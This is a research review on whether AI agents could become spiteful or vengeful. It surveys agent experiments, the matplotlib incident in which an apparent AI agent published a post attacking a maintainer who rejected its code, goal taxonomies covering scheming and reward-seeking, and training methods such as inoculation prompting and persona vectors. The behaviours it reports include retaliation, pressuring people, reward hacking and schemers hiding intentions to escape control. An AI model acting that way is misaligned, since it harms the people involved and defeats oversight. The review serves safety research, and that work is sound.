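People tend to favour their own group even when researchers assign the groups at random. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) repeated a classic experiment on this bias with 64 agents based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each agent played a school pupil and divided points between two other pupils by choosing one of 13 options. The seventh option split the points roughly evenly, and lower-numbered options favoured the first pupil.

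When both pupils were from the same group, the agents chose close to the middle, between 6.5 and 6.9 on average. When the first pupil was from the agent's own group and the second was from the other group, the averages fell to between 2.8 and 4.7. One agent gave the pupil from its own group 19 points and the other pupil −14, and said it wanted to support its own group.

Every option that helped one pupil hurt the other, so the experiment can't fully separate loyalty from spite towards the other group. But the bias was weakest when each point gained by one pupil took about two from the other, and strongest when it took only about half a point. This hints at loyalty rather than spite, because an agent that wanted to hurt the other group should have most favoured the options that did the most damage.

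The bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. It came back when they undermined that belief, for example by saying that no real people were taking part. GPT-4o-mini therefore treated people better than other agents, as long as it believed they were people. That may not protect people much if a model thinks a real conversation is a test and the person in it is fictional.

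Chen's results give further reason to doubt that group labels make models hostile. In experiments like the one with the school pupils, agents have no points of their own to lose. Among the twelve OpenAI models where a label alone had a large effect, letting agents keep points for themselves reduced the average advantage they gave their own group from about 6 points out of 10 to about 2.

The agents' choices depended more on what they had seen others do. When Chen showed GPT-6 Astra a history in which each group favoured itself, it gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other. After a history of equal sharing, the difference was almost zero. When its own group had favoured the other one, GPT-6 Astra did the same, by 6.7 points. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity to the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own. When the other group robbed and excluded the agents' group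 for five rounds, the agents didn't consistently turn against it, as some models favoured their own group more and others favoured it less.

A model that imitates its group could still join in persecution without wanting anyone to suffer, and many copies working together might do so on a large scale. Developers could prevent this by changing what the agents see each other do, but that wouldn't work on agents with a fixed preference for harm.

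### What models choose when they have to do the work

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) studied the preferences of 20 models, up to GPT-5.4, by having them choose between pairs of tasks and then carry out the one they chose. The models tended to avoid questions with a high risk of harm, and would choose one over an otherwise similar question about a third of the time. They would choose a question with an unwelcome honest answer even less often, about one time in seven.

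A model that enjoyed upsetting people would presumably have chosen unwelcome answers more often, but this result is only weak evidence against spite because developers train models not to upset users. The users in the experiment had also done nothing to provoke the models, so a vengeful model would have had no reason to behave differently from a kind one.

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that come with new models, include some similar measurements. According to *AI Revealed Preferences*, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6 report how a task's harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency affect a model's choices. A preference for harmless tasks is reassuring, but it doesn't show how the model would treat someone who had insulted it.

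### Incidents outside the laboratory

Real incidents are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody controls the conditions. Soon after Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, the chatbot threatened some users. It had no means to carry out its threats, and a chatbot playing a hostile character can produce such messages without any lasting wish to hurt anyone.

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used charting library matplotlib, rejected a contribution from an account named MJ Rathbun. The account appeared to belong to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, a program for autonomous agents. According to Willison (2026), the contribution was a minor performance improvement, and the account answered the rejection with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

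Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the agent acted autonomously and tried to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting its code. If he is right about the shaming, the attack was at least partly a means of getting the code accepted, and the agent could have pressured him without caring whether he suffered. It would have helped to know whether the agent kept attacking him after it had nothing left to gain.

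It is also unclear how much the agent did on its own. Shambaugh didn't know who owned it, so its instructions may have encouraged this sort of reply. In *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, 404 Media called it an "alleged AI agent" and pointed out that people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to produce impressive behaviour. The incident is good evidence that an agent, or someone using one, can quickly publish a personal attack, but it is weak evidence of vengefulness.

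### Why the results differ

The choice of models can't fully explain the difference between the two studies' results, because two of the models punished readily in one study and favored rewards in the other. DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini both punished unfair allocators more often than people did. In the public goods game, DeepSeek-V3 hardly punished at all, and o3-mini gave more rewards than punishments.

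One possible reason is that the two games offer different choices. An observer who can only punish or accept an unfair split may treat the choice as a question of whether unfairness is acceptable, and models have learned to reject it. An agent in the public goods game can express the same view by rewarding members who contribute. If so, the frequent punishment that Liu and colleagues found may mostly reflect a strict fairness norm that the models had no milder way to express. They could test this by letting observers pay to compensate the receiver.

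A prompt's wording can also produce or remove effects that have nothing to do with the model's motives. In Chen's experiment, GPT-4.1-mini gave all ten points to one recipient in more than half of its choices when the instructions said it would receive nothing either way, but in only 25% without that sentence. Rewriting the task in plainer prose removed the effect of past interactions on some of the smaller models, but not on the strongest ones. Results from a single prompt are therefore less reliable for small models.

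Personas don't consistently make models harsher or gentler. They lowered GPT-4o's rate of punishment, presumably because some of the personas cared more about money than fairness. A persona with a grievance could have the opposite effect. Several of these experiments use agents to imitate people, so they may be better evidence of how a model predicts people behave than of what the usual assistant would do.

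Researchers can also mistake norm enforcement for malice. In another part of Chen's study, agents learned that a member of their own group had cheated, and could give up one point to disavow the cheat publicly. At least 96% of agents did so on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. When the rest of the group condemned the cheat first, some of the stronger models disavowed the cheat less often, with rates falling from 100% to 67%. When the group excused the cheat, the rate fell to 44% on GPT-4.1, 42% on GPT-4o and 8% on o3.

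These agents followed the group's lead, which suggests that they were enforcing a norm or protecting their own standing. A vengeful agent would have had more reason to act when everyone else let the cheater off. But disavowing someone takes no points from them, so these agents might behave differently if they could do real damage.

Differences between model generations are the hardest to explain. Among the smallest OpenAI models that Affonso tested, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The newer models' reasoning might have caused these changes, but *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that generations also differ in their training data, size, human feedback and safety training, any of which could change how a model treats an opponent.

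The next table shows the newest models used in each main experiment and whether an agent could give something up to make another player worse off.

| Study | Newest models | Could an agent pay to harm? | Were there innocent targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini | Yes | Yes |
| Cross and colleagues | GPT-4o | Yes | No |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | o3-mini | Yes | Yes |
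| Teo | Qwen 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | No | Yes |
| Affonso, on retaliation | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | Yes |
| Chen | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Yes |

In this group of studies, all the evidence on paying to harm others comes from old models. The studies of models from 2026 measured cooperation, sharing and withholding instead. It would be risky to assume that newer models behave like their predecessors, or even like each other. When a member of its group cheated, Claude Haiku 4.5 paid to disavow the cheat every time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 12% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

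## Why lists of possible AI goals rarely include these preferences

Researchers who want to predict or explain an AI system's behaviour often start from a list of goals it might have. Most published lists have no entry for spite or vengefulness, although nearly all have a broader category that could include them.

### What the lists include

In her 2022 report *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Ajeya Cotra described an AI that learns to do whatever earns high ratings, including deceiving the people who give them. Cotra argued that this AI would have a reason to take control from people whether it wanted the ratings themselves or had some other goal that high ratings served.

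Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) divides trained models into four types. Training saints pursue the goal that training rewards. A second type pursues some other goal, without deliberately trying to score well in training. Reward-seekers want a high score on the task in front of them, and schemers aim for high scores to gain power later.

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) sets out six hypotheses about the goals of Agent-3, the automated AI researcher in the *AI 2027* scenario. Agent-3 might follow its written specification, do what its developers intended, or adopt a distorted version of either. It might want reward, or something that went along with reward in training, such as knowledge or resources. The sixth hypothesis covers any other goals, including those absorbed from science fiction.

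*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen et al., 2025) argues that training strengthens a motivation to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets it strengthened. Three kinds of motivation do best. Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence over how the finished AI behaves. Schemers want that influence as a means to a long-term goal. Kludges are mixtures of narrower motivations that together earn high reward. Habits learned from text can also survive even if they aren't the best way to earn reward.

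Two official documents have a wider purpose. The EU's code of practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, lists ten "propensities" that developers should consider as possible sources of risk, including misalignment with human values, lawlessness, power-seeking, and collusion or conflict with other AI systems. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page, developers can rely on this chapter to comply with the AI Act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts loss of control under malfunctions.

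| List | Main categories | Where vengefulness could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Reward, or another goal that high ratings serve | Another goal |
| Carlsmith | Training saints, models with other goals, reward-seekers, schemers | Models with other goals, or schemers |
| Kokotajlo | Specified, intended, distorted, reward, proxies, other | Other |
| Mallen and colleagues | Fitness-seekers, schemers, kludges | Schemers or kludges |
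| EU code of practice | Ten propensities | Misalignment with human values, or conflict with other AIs |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Malfunctions, under loss of control |

The first four lists mostly sort goals by how they relate to training and give little detail about what the AI wants. In Mallen and colleagues' standard example, a schemer wants paperclips, but a schemer could just as well want its developer to suffer. A model that had picked up a habit of retaliation from stories and made no long-term plans would count as a kludge.

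Kokotajlo also allows for if-else goals, where an AI pursues one goal if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. Vengefulness has this form, with a perceived wrong as the condition. Kokotajlo and two colleagues gave probabilities of 80%, 90% and 80% that if-else goals would feature prominently in Agent-3. Their example is an AI that pursues reward except where its specification clearly forbids it, so these figures should not be read as estimates of vengefulness.

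Spite may also be missing because it doesn't look like a goal. An AI could have almost any main goal and still hold grudges. In the comments on *What goals will AIs have?*, the forum version of his list, Kokotajlo wondered whether he should have written about "traits", "principles" or "virtues" instead of goals.

The lists don't mention spite or vengefulness by name, but they don't rule them out. This is a problem in practice because a developer who checks for "other goals" has no particular reason to find out what an agent does after another agent cheats it.

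### A report that does name them

The clearest exception is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report on what happens when many AI systems interact. Hammond and colleagues think it plausible that evolution gave people conflict-prone dispositions such as vengefulness, aggression, risk-seeking and spitefulness towards out-groups. They argue that training could give AI systems similar dispositions if developers select them for outperforming each other or give them directly opposed objectives.

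Hammond and colleagues give human data as a second source. Developers already measure whether models have picked up human prejudices about sex or ethnicity. Hammond and colleagues extend this concern to habits that make conflict worse, such as vengefulness, the mistaken belief that one side can gain only if the other loses, and a tendency to think that whatever suits oneself is fair.

In a footnote, they add that cooperation often depends on a willingness to punish defectors. They consider vengefulness a crude way to achieve this, and think carefully calibrated punishments would probably work better.

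Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play a repeated cooperation game over several generations, with later agents able to inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini agents were often below 60%. This suggests that models with similar abilities can have different dispositions, and that those differences can affect a whole population. The result isn't evidence of spite, since an agent that only wants more for itself will also stop cooperating.

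Hammond and colleagues say researchers have given relatively little thought to how interaction between agents could select for worrying traits. They list questions that remain largely unanswered, including whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more prone to conflict than those rewarded for absolute performance.

This exception is weaker support for taking spite seriously than it might seem, because Hammond and colleagues repeat an existing argument for a wider audience and offer no new evidence that AI systems are becoming spiteful. For the effects of competition, they cite DiGiovanni and colleagues, Possajennikov and Hendrycks, whose work the section on competition described.

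### Possible reasons for the omission

Authors seldom explain what they left out, so most explanations are guesses. Kokotajlo does give a reason for leaving out most specific goals in his "other" category, which is that it is hard to tell a plausible story about why an AI would develop them. That is a good reason to leave out a desire for blue buildings, but a weaker one for leaving out vengefulness, which an AI could plausibly develop through competition or from human text. This doesn't mean that vengefulness is likely.

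Another possible reason is the influential picture of dangerous AI as indifferent to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that an AI would neither hate people nor love them, but could use their atoms for something else. This corrects the mistaken belief, encouraged by films, that a machine has to be hostile to be dangerous. But an AI could still hate people. Yudkowsky was also writing long before developers built AI systems by training them to imitate billions of pages of human writing.

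A more substantial argument is that an AI's exact goal hardly matters, because an AI with almost any long-term goal would seek power. Mallen and colleagues say that schemers' goals could vary widely, but that we can predict fairly reliably that schemers will try to gain long-term power. It makes sense for someone trying to prevent a takeover to concentrate on what these systems have in common. A vengeful schemer would hide its intentions and try to escape control just as one that wanted to make paperclips would, and many of the same safeguards would apply.

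However, the argument doesn't cover what an AI would do with power once it had it, or an AI that retaliates immediately without any long-term goal. In a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen himself stresses that AIs that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes later, depending on their motives.

A focus on extinction makes it easier to overlook such differences, because every takeover then looks like the same total loss. Researchers who worry about takeover do rank misaligned motivations, but mostly by how likely they are to lead to one. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* treats some motivations as much more dangerous than others. It proposes giving an AI a harmless desire for high scores, so that flawed training strengthens that desire instead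 of something worse. The worst outcomes it mentions are long-term power-seeking and emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training.

Suspicion of anthropomorphism is probably another reason these preferences are rarely listed. Revenge is a very human motive, and people readily see human motives in machines that don't have them. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think it is increasingly meaningful to talk about AI systems' dispositions, because the systems behave in increasingly human-like ways. Marks and colleagues go further and recommend anthropomorphic reasoning about AI assistants, because they see an assistant as a character built from human text.

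Training on human text weakens the objection, but only for systems whose behaviour still depends on that text. We also can't infer from such training which human traits a model will acquire, and the evidence on personas gives little sign that ordinary assistants are vengeful. Still, avoiding anthropomorphism can't be the only reason these preferences are left out, because the lists already include quite human traits. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might develop curiosity, or something like boredom, and compares AI systems to drug addicts and to idealistic employees who give in to office pressure. If an AI might develop boredom because repetitive situations are often traps, it might also develop a desire for revenge where retaliation makes others back off.

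Official documents tend to attribute malice to people rather than to AI. Bengio and colleagues' report separates malicious use from malfunctions, so an AI that wanted to hurt someone would count as malfunctioning. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls on developers to consider the "motivation of malicious actors", meaning people who might misuse a model. Its glossary includes hostile operations by AI models among insider threats, but the human examples are disgruntled employees and spies, while the AI example is a model copying itself out of the company.

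This division makes sense for much of what governments worry about, since people are behind most deliberate harm that involves AI today. The code also requires developers to guard against sabotage by hostile models. But human misuse and hostile models need different safeguards. A misuse filter checks for malicious requests, such as a user asking for help with an attack, so it could miss a vengeful agent that does harm after an innocent request because of something another agent did an hour earlier.

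Even when a database includes this risk, its classification can be confusing. PromptRiskDB's entry *Undesirable Dispositions from Competition*, based on a report by Hammond and colleagues, lists the intent as "unintentional". That is presumably true of the developers, but a spiteful agent would intend the harm.

Finally, some people might avoid writing about vengeful AI for fear of helping to cause it. Kokotajlo cites a preliminary experiment in which training a model on documents about reward hacking made it more likely to hack its rewards. Articles about vengeful AI could conceivably have a similar effect. But the same fear would be a reason to leave out scheming and power-seeking, which the lists' authors discuss at length. A few research papers would also add very little to the existing fiction about vengeful machines, and developers could filter them out of their training data if they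 turned out to do harm.

### What leaving out a hypothesis can cost

A short list of possible goals can mislead an investigator. Suppose an AI agent uses some of its own computing budget to delete a rival agent's work. The work was already finished, so deleting it frees no computing time, and nobody had told the agent to do it. The investigator considers three explanations: the agent has the goal its developers intended and made a mistake, it is seeking reward, or it is seeking power.

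The investigator starts with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for these explanations. The chance that an agent would do such a thing is 0.001 with the intended goal, 0.01 if it seeks reward and 0.02 if it seeks power. All of these numbers are invented. Bayes' rule says to multiply each starting probability by the matching chance, then divide each result by their total:

0.2 × 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.02) ≈ 0.53

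Power-seeking therefore has a probability of 53% and looks like the best explanation. The investigator might also consider vengefulness, with a starting probability of only 1%, subtracted from that of the intended goal. But a vengeful agent would have a 50% chance of deleting the work.

| Explanation | Chance of the deletion | Start, short list | Result, short list | Start, long list | Result, long list |
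|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 0.001 | 50% | 7% | 49% | 4% |
| Reward-seeking | 0.01 | 30% | 40% | 30% | 24% |
| Power-seeking | 0.02 | 20% | 53% | 20% | 32% |
| Vengefulness | 0.5 | – | – | 1% | 40% |

Adding vengefulness to the list makes it the most likely explanation, even though the investigator's evidence hasn't changed. The investigator couldn't have noticed the omission from the short list's final percentages, because they add up to 100% whether or not the list includes the true explanation. A better warning sign is that the deletion was very unlikely under every explanation the investigator considered.

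A catch-all category helps only if the investigator can say what it predicts. Suppose the investigator gives "some other goal" the same 1% and, having nothing specific in mind, guesses that it would lead to a deletion with probability 0.01. After the deletion, the category's probability is still only about 1.3%, so the investigator doesn't pursue it.

Someone who mistakes vengefulness for power-seeking might reduce the agent's budget and remove its access to other systems. This would limit what the agent could do, but it would still want to retaliate and might find another way.

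An investigator with the short list would also have no reason to check whether the rival had wronged the agent first, because none of the three explanations depends on a grievance. But the answer matters to how likely vengefulness is. The figure of 0.5 applies only if the rival had wronged the agent. If the investigator doesn't know and thinks there is a 10% chance that it had, the chance that a vengeful agent would delete the work is only 0.05, and the probability of vengefulness is about 6%. That probability rises to 40% if the agent's records show that the rival had tampered with its files, and falls to almost zero if they show no grievance, real or imagined.

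The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. When the agent has a grievance, vengefulness ends up more probable than power-seeking if its starting probability is above 0.8%, but a starting probability of 0.1% would leave it at only about 6%. The longer list also omits deterrence, even though the agent may have been trying to stop the rival from doing it again. If deterrence has the same starting probability (1%) and likelihood (0.5) as vengefulness, each ends up at about 29%, and the investigator needs a test like those described earlier, such as a chance to retaliate in secret, to tell them apart.

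### The case against adding them

The example assumes at least a 1% chance of vengefulness, which critics could reasonably call too high. Nobody has measured how often it occurs, and the experiments on current models are compatible with its being very rare. But forecasters have described other unlikely possibilities in detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that working out specific hypotheses is valuable even when a particular one is unlikely.

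A deeper objection is that ordinary assistant training doesn't seem to select for vengefulness. An assistant that answers one user at a time gains nothing by holding a grudge, and raters would mark it down for insulting people. By Mallen and colleagues' standard, that makes vengefulness a poor candidate. They also suggest that training may weaken tendencies that go unused, because a network can be simpler without them. If so, a desire for revenge that a model picked up from text might fade during long training in which nobody wrongs it.

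Mallen and colleagues don't think that selection alone determines which motivations a model ends up with, though. Much of current models' behaviour still comes from the text they first learned from, and many models probably finish training without discovering some of the cheating that would have increased their reward. A tendency to retaliate could survive in the same way, particularly if it barely reduces the model's reward in training. They expect the influence of text to shrink as developers train models harder, so this argument may become weaker with time.

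The follow-up post adds that the selection model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them. It isn't clear whether reflection would make an AI more or less vengeful. An AI that thought carefully about its own treatment might conclude that its developers had wronged it, or that revenge was pointless.

The objection about selection also applies to only one kind of training. It doesn't apply to agents that compete with each other for reward, because a reputation for retaliation can increase an agent's reward. Investigators therefore have a stronger reason to add vengefulness to the list for trading agents or negotiators than for a homework helper.

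Critics could also say that these preferences don't need a separate entry because broader categories already cover them. The EU code's list of ten propensities is not meant to be complete, since its glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, and a developer who found a vengeful model could hardly ignore it just because the list doesn't mention vengefulness. But categories like "misalignment with human values" mainly help developers classify a problem that someone has already found. Reading them wouldn't give a developer the idea of provoking an agent to see how it reacts.

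The hardest objection to answer is that the lists could grow without limit. If vengefulness belongs on them, then so might jealousy, wounded pride, religious zeal and loyalty to an old version of the model. Kokotajlo notes that the vast majority of possible goals are "other". Each new entry takes time to test for and makes it easier to explain any event after the fact by inventing a motive that fits it. For example, an investigator could add "a desire to delete files", give it a 0.9 chance of causing a deletion, and mistake that fit for strong evidence of the motive.

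Two conditions would exclude most of these candidates. First, there should be some reason to expect the motive apart from the event under investigation. Second, believing in the motive should change what the investigator does next. The desire to delete files fails the first condition. Boredom may meet the first, but in this example the investigator would probably respond to it as they would to an ordinary mistake. Vengefulness meets both, because researchers had described how it might arise before any such incident, and an investigator who suspects it would look for a grievance. General spite is a weaker candidate, at least for ordinary assistants, because it is rarer than vengefulness in people, so a model has less of it to copy.

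### Whether severity should decide

Supporters of including these preferences can reply that the severity of harm matters as well as its probability. If a vengeful AI with great power could cause far more suffering than an indifferent one, it might deserve attention even if it is very unlikely. The EU code takes the same approach in principle, since signatories are supposed to settle doubts about its list of risks by considering both probability and severity.

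Nobody knows how much worse a vengeful AI would be than a power-seeking one. In the example, power-seeking starts out 20 times as likely as vengefulness. If a vengeful AI would be twice as bad, vengefulness contributes a tenth as much expected harm as power-seeking. If it would be 20 times as bad, the two contribute equally. If it would be 2,000 times as bad, vengefulness contributes 100 times as much and should dominate the research agenda.

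People could defend any of these figures. Someone who thinks extinction is terrible mainly because it would prevent a vast and happy future may think suffering under a vengeful AI would be only somewhat worse, while someone who prioritizes preventing suffering may think it would be at least thousands of times worse. The disagreement is partly about ethics, so better experiments on AI systems can't resolve it. Multiplying a guessed probability by a guessed severity can also support almost any conclusion, including that we should worry most about some even stranger motive.

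Severity estimates also skip several steps. To cause the worst outcomes, an agent that deletes a rival's files out of revenge would still need the power to make people suffer on a huge scale and the wish to do so for a very long time. Comparing this risk with that of a power-seeking system requires estimating how likely each step is, as well as how bad the final outcome would be.

I think these objections are strong enough that severity shouldn't determine how much of safety research goes to spite. They matter much less for deciding whether to add one more explanation to a list.

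Checking an agent's records for a grievance might take an hour. That is worth doing if vengefulness has even a 1% chance of explaining the agent's behavior and would call for a different response, whatever one thinks about suffering on an astronomical scale. Adding a version of an existing multi-agent test in which the agent is provoked would take more work, but it might also prevent ordinary harms, such as an agent with access to a company's email taking revenge on an employee.

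## Reducing spite through training, and whether that would help

A developer might provoke a trading agent in a test and find that it gives up its own points to hurt whoever cheated it. Restricting the agent's access wouldn't stop it from wanting revenge. Macé and colleagues propose changing training so that such agents are less likely to arise.

### Changing rewards, tasks and examples

The simplest proposal is to select agents on their own scores instead of their rank. This removes the reward for lowering a rival's score, but spite can still raise an agent's own score if rivals see it and back off, as in the game with two producers, where α = 1/3 was stable.

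Developers could counter this by also rewarding agents for benefiting others. If they selected producers on their own profit plus half of their rival's, α = 0 would become stable, because no other weight scores higher against a selfish rival. But if rivals couldn't see an agent's weight, the same bonus would select for α = −0.5, which is quite altruistic. So to choose the right bonus, developers would need to know how much the agents can learn about each other.

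Giving an agent a bonus for its rival's payoff doesn't help in zero-sum games. The rival's payoff is always the negative of the agent's, so adding half of it just halves the agent's reward and leaves its best moves unchanged. Macé and colleagues suggest replacing these games with other tasks that teach the same skills, except in safety methods that need opponents, such as debate, in which two AIs argue against each other. They would also remove games like Chicken, where aggression makes others retreat. Removing those may be hard for developers of trading agents, which will meet such situations in real markets.

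Another proposal is to search for inputs that provoke spite and penalise the agent for spiteful responses. This could help with punishments that training never tests, such as the endless punishment in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Developers could script some defections and penalise agents that punish for longer than the two rounds needed to deter defection. The search would still miss provocations that nobody thought of.

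Macé and colleagues also suggest filtering vengeful examples out of the data and telling the people who write demonstrations how to respond when another agent cheats. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that adding good examples can work better than removing bad ones. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI lowered this to 31%, while adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up roughly 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%.

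The added documents described situations like those in the test, but the improvement carried over to questions without matching documents, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Performance on capability tests fell by at most four percentage points. Adding stories about AIs that respond fairly when someone cheats them might therefore do more good than removing revenge stories such as *The Count of Monte Cristo* from the training data. This is only an analogy, since the scenarios covered risks such as deception and power-seeking rather than revenge.

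### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Developers can't always remove bad examples, because the same example may also teach something useful. Inoculation prompting, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inoculation Prompting*, tries to keep the useful part. Before fine-tuning, developers edit the training examples to include an instruction to show the unwanted trait. They then train the model as usual, and leave the instruction out when people use the model.

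In one experiment, every answer in the training data was in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits from ordinary training. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to each training example, the model learned to use capitals but almost always answered new questions in English.

Tan and colleagues then tried the method on emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented the misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

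They attribute this to the instruction making the examples less surprising. If a prompt asking for a malicious assistant already makes malicious code likely, training puts less pressure on the model to become malicious in general. The instruction has to describe the trait. A similar-looking prompt that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such effect, and prompts that mentioned malice worked better than those that mentioned only evil.

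Tan and colleagues tested the method only in fine-tuning on fixed examples. But *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning.

### When the behaviour comes back

An inoculated model may keep the bad trait and show it only in some contexts. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on five kinds of harmful advice, using the "malicious, evil" instruction. The inoculated models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time when the researchers restored the instruction.

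Harmless prompts can make an inoculated model behave badly, just as a request to be evil can. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that "You are a direct, honest assistant" made inoculated GPT-4.1 models misaligned, but not the original model. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to identify as Hitler when questions had a particular format. Inoculation mostly prevented this when there was no system prompt, but with the inoculation prompt, the inoculated models identified as Hitler nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models that had never been inoculated. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes brought the persona back.

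Kwon and colleagues found that a prompt is more likely to bring the trait back the more closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity during inoculated training. This similarity predicted the trait's return better than the prompt's wording did. For the small Qwen model, it had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts. Developers could use this measure to look for dangerous prompts before release, although the study shows only a correlation.

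Simpler remedies have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for answers in a coding format. Training GPT-4.1 on its own outputs reduced the problem. With the inoculation prompt, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, about half the rate after training on another model's outputs, and harmless variants of the prompt no longer caused misalignment.

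This weakness matters more for vengefulness than for most traits. A vengeful agent behaves well until it has a grievance, so a developer who tests an inoculated agent only in friendly conversations will see nothing wrong, whether or not the method worked. A quarrel after deployment could also resemble those in the training data closely enough to bring the vengefulness back.

### Newer versions of inoculation

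Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduce this problem by leaving the inoculation prompt off some examples. They pick out a set of examples, 5% of the data, that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. All the other examples get the usual inoculation prompt. They repeat the selected examples until these fill a quarter of training, and pair them with many different prompts that don't ask for the bad behaviour. This trains the model directly to behave well in many contexts.

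In all six experiments, the unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts than it did with standard inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. But letting bad examples into the clean set can undo the benefit, because it made the unwanted trait spread much more. Inoculating good examples by mistake did little harm. This could be a serious problem for vengefulness, because a harsh but justified penalty and an act of revenge may look the same in a transcript. Developers would do better to leave doubtful cases out of the clean set.

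Riché and colleagues replace the inoculation prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. They first train the adapter on examples of the unwanted trait. They then attach it to the model and hold it fixed while a second adapter learns from the mixed data. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second. The first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, so training pushes the second less toward learning it.

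Adapters work even when a model refuses to show the trait on request. A safety-trained model wouldn't produce hate speech when the inoculation prompt asked for it, so prompting didn't stop it from learning hate speech, but adapters did. In three tests for harmful responses to innocent prompts, the simplest adapters also created no new ones. However, they lost more of the wanted trait than prompting did. Two other, more complex versions kept more of it but let more of the bad behaviour return. Averaged over nine experiments, the adapters offered the best trade-offs, but the uncertainty is too large to tell by how much.

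### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method that works directly on a model's internal activity. A developer gives a short definition of a trait, and software generates prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite. The persona vector is the difference in the model's average activity between the two kinds of answer. Developers can then use it to steer the model, as in the emotion study.

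In preventative steering, developers add the vector for a bad trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. As with inoculation, the vector supplies the trait so that the model doesn't have to learn it. Anthropic reports that this limited "evil", sycophancy and hallucination in two small open models with little or no loss of general ability. Subtracting the vector after training also worked, but made the models less capable. Developers can also use the vectors to find training examples likely to strengthen a trait, including some that another language model failed to flag.

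Preventative steering can change behaviour that developers didn't mean to change. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) applied it to sycophancy and hallucination in three models. In the smaller Qwen model, strong steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 72.3% to 4.4%, yet the model still hallucinated heavily. In Llama, steering against sycophancy raised the success rate on the same benchmark from 8.2% to 11.9%. Neither change showed up in tests of general ability. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

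### Whether these methods would work on spite

The table shows which unwanted traits these studies tried to suppress.

| Method | Unwanted traits tested | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | General malice, Spanish, capital letters | The trait can return under other prompts |
| Stratified inoculation | Sycophancy, capital letters, poetic style, three kinds of harmful advice | Needs reliably clean examples |
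| Inoculation adapters | General malice, hate speech, sycophancy, poetic style, a cipher | Can weaken the wanted trait |
| Preventative steering | "Evil", sycophancy, hallucination | Can change which harmful requests a model refuses |

None of the studies tested spite or vengefulness. The closest traits they tested were "evil" and general malice. A method that prevents those might also prevent spite that comes from imitating a villain, but it might not prevent vengefulness in a stern, principled character who isn't evil in most respects. Inoculation prompts have to describe the trait they target, so developers would probably need a prompt that describes wanting wrongdoers to suffer.

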